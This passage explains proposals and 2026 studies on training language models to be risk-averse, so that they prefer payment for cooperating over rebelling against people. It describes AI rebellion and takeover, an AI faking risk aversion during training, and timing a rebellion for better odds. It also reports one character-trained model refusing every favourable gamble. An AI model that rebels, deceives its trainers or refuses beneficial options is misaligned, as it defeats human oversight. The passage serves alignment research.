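Thornley and MacAskill reply that a small payment can make a disaster less bad for the AI. In their example, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that a successful rebellion would prevent. A rebellion has a 50% chance of success, so an AI that rebels faces a 10% chance of the full catastrophe. An AI that cooperates has a 51% chance of being paid, so it faces only a 9.8% chance of a catastrophe with no payment to soften it, and it therefore prefers to cooperate.

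This reply works only if the AI can still receive and use the payment after the catastrophe. It also works poorly for instructions that multiply a very small risk. If following an instruction would make a catastrophe 1,000 times more likely, the AI would obey only if it were more than 99.9% sure it could use its payment after the catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining CARA with a goal such as maximising human welfare unless there are other constraints.

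Cautious AIs might also wait to rebel until their chances of success improve. A risk-neutral AI might rebel too early and fail, which would give people much more convincing evidence of danger than a confession made in exchange for money. But getting that evidence requires letting an AI attempt a rebellion that has a real chance of succeeding. Paying an AI to reveal its goals seems safer, provided that it is actually risk-averse and wasn't just pretending to be during training.

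### Does the caution carry over to higher stakes?

Nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so it has to learn caution from small gambles. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether such caution carries over to much larger stakes in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on hypothetical choices with prizes of up to \$100, then offered it choices with astronomically large prizes. The table shows how often it chose the safe option, which stood for cooperation.

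| Training | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Activation steering | 39% |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 70% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with some tied options | about 70% |

Activation steering changes the model's internal signals while it runs. The learned caution carried over, at least in part, across 98 orders of magnitude, and the researchers found similar effects in other models. They conclude that the caution isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. A system that makes the safe choice 70% of the time, given five independent opportunities to rebel, would choose safely every time in only about 17% of cases.

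The model might also have learned how to answer a particular type of question. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did not train on the test format. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character, including the CARA formula, and trained four newer models to behave as if that description were always in their instructions.

The researchers then changed the form of the test, for example by hiding the decision inside a larger task or asking the model to act through a software tool. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original format. Without a menu of options, the models trained on the original format often repeated their usual answer template and put the whole budget into the gamble. On the two Gemma models,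 however, the earlier training methods did as well as character training or better.

Character training had side effects. All four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, and one turned down every favourable gamble in a test for excessive caution. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

Thornley co-authored both studies, so independent replications would be useful. The gambles were also hypothetical, and a model may choose differently when it can keep the money. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training on real gambles with prizes below \$1,000 and testing with prizes of up to \$100,000, but even a \$100,000 prize is very different from a real opportunity to seize power.
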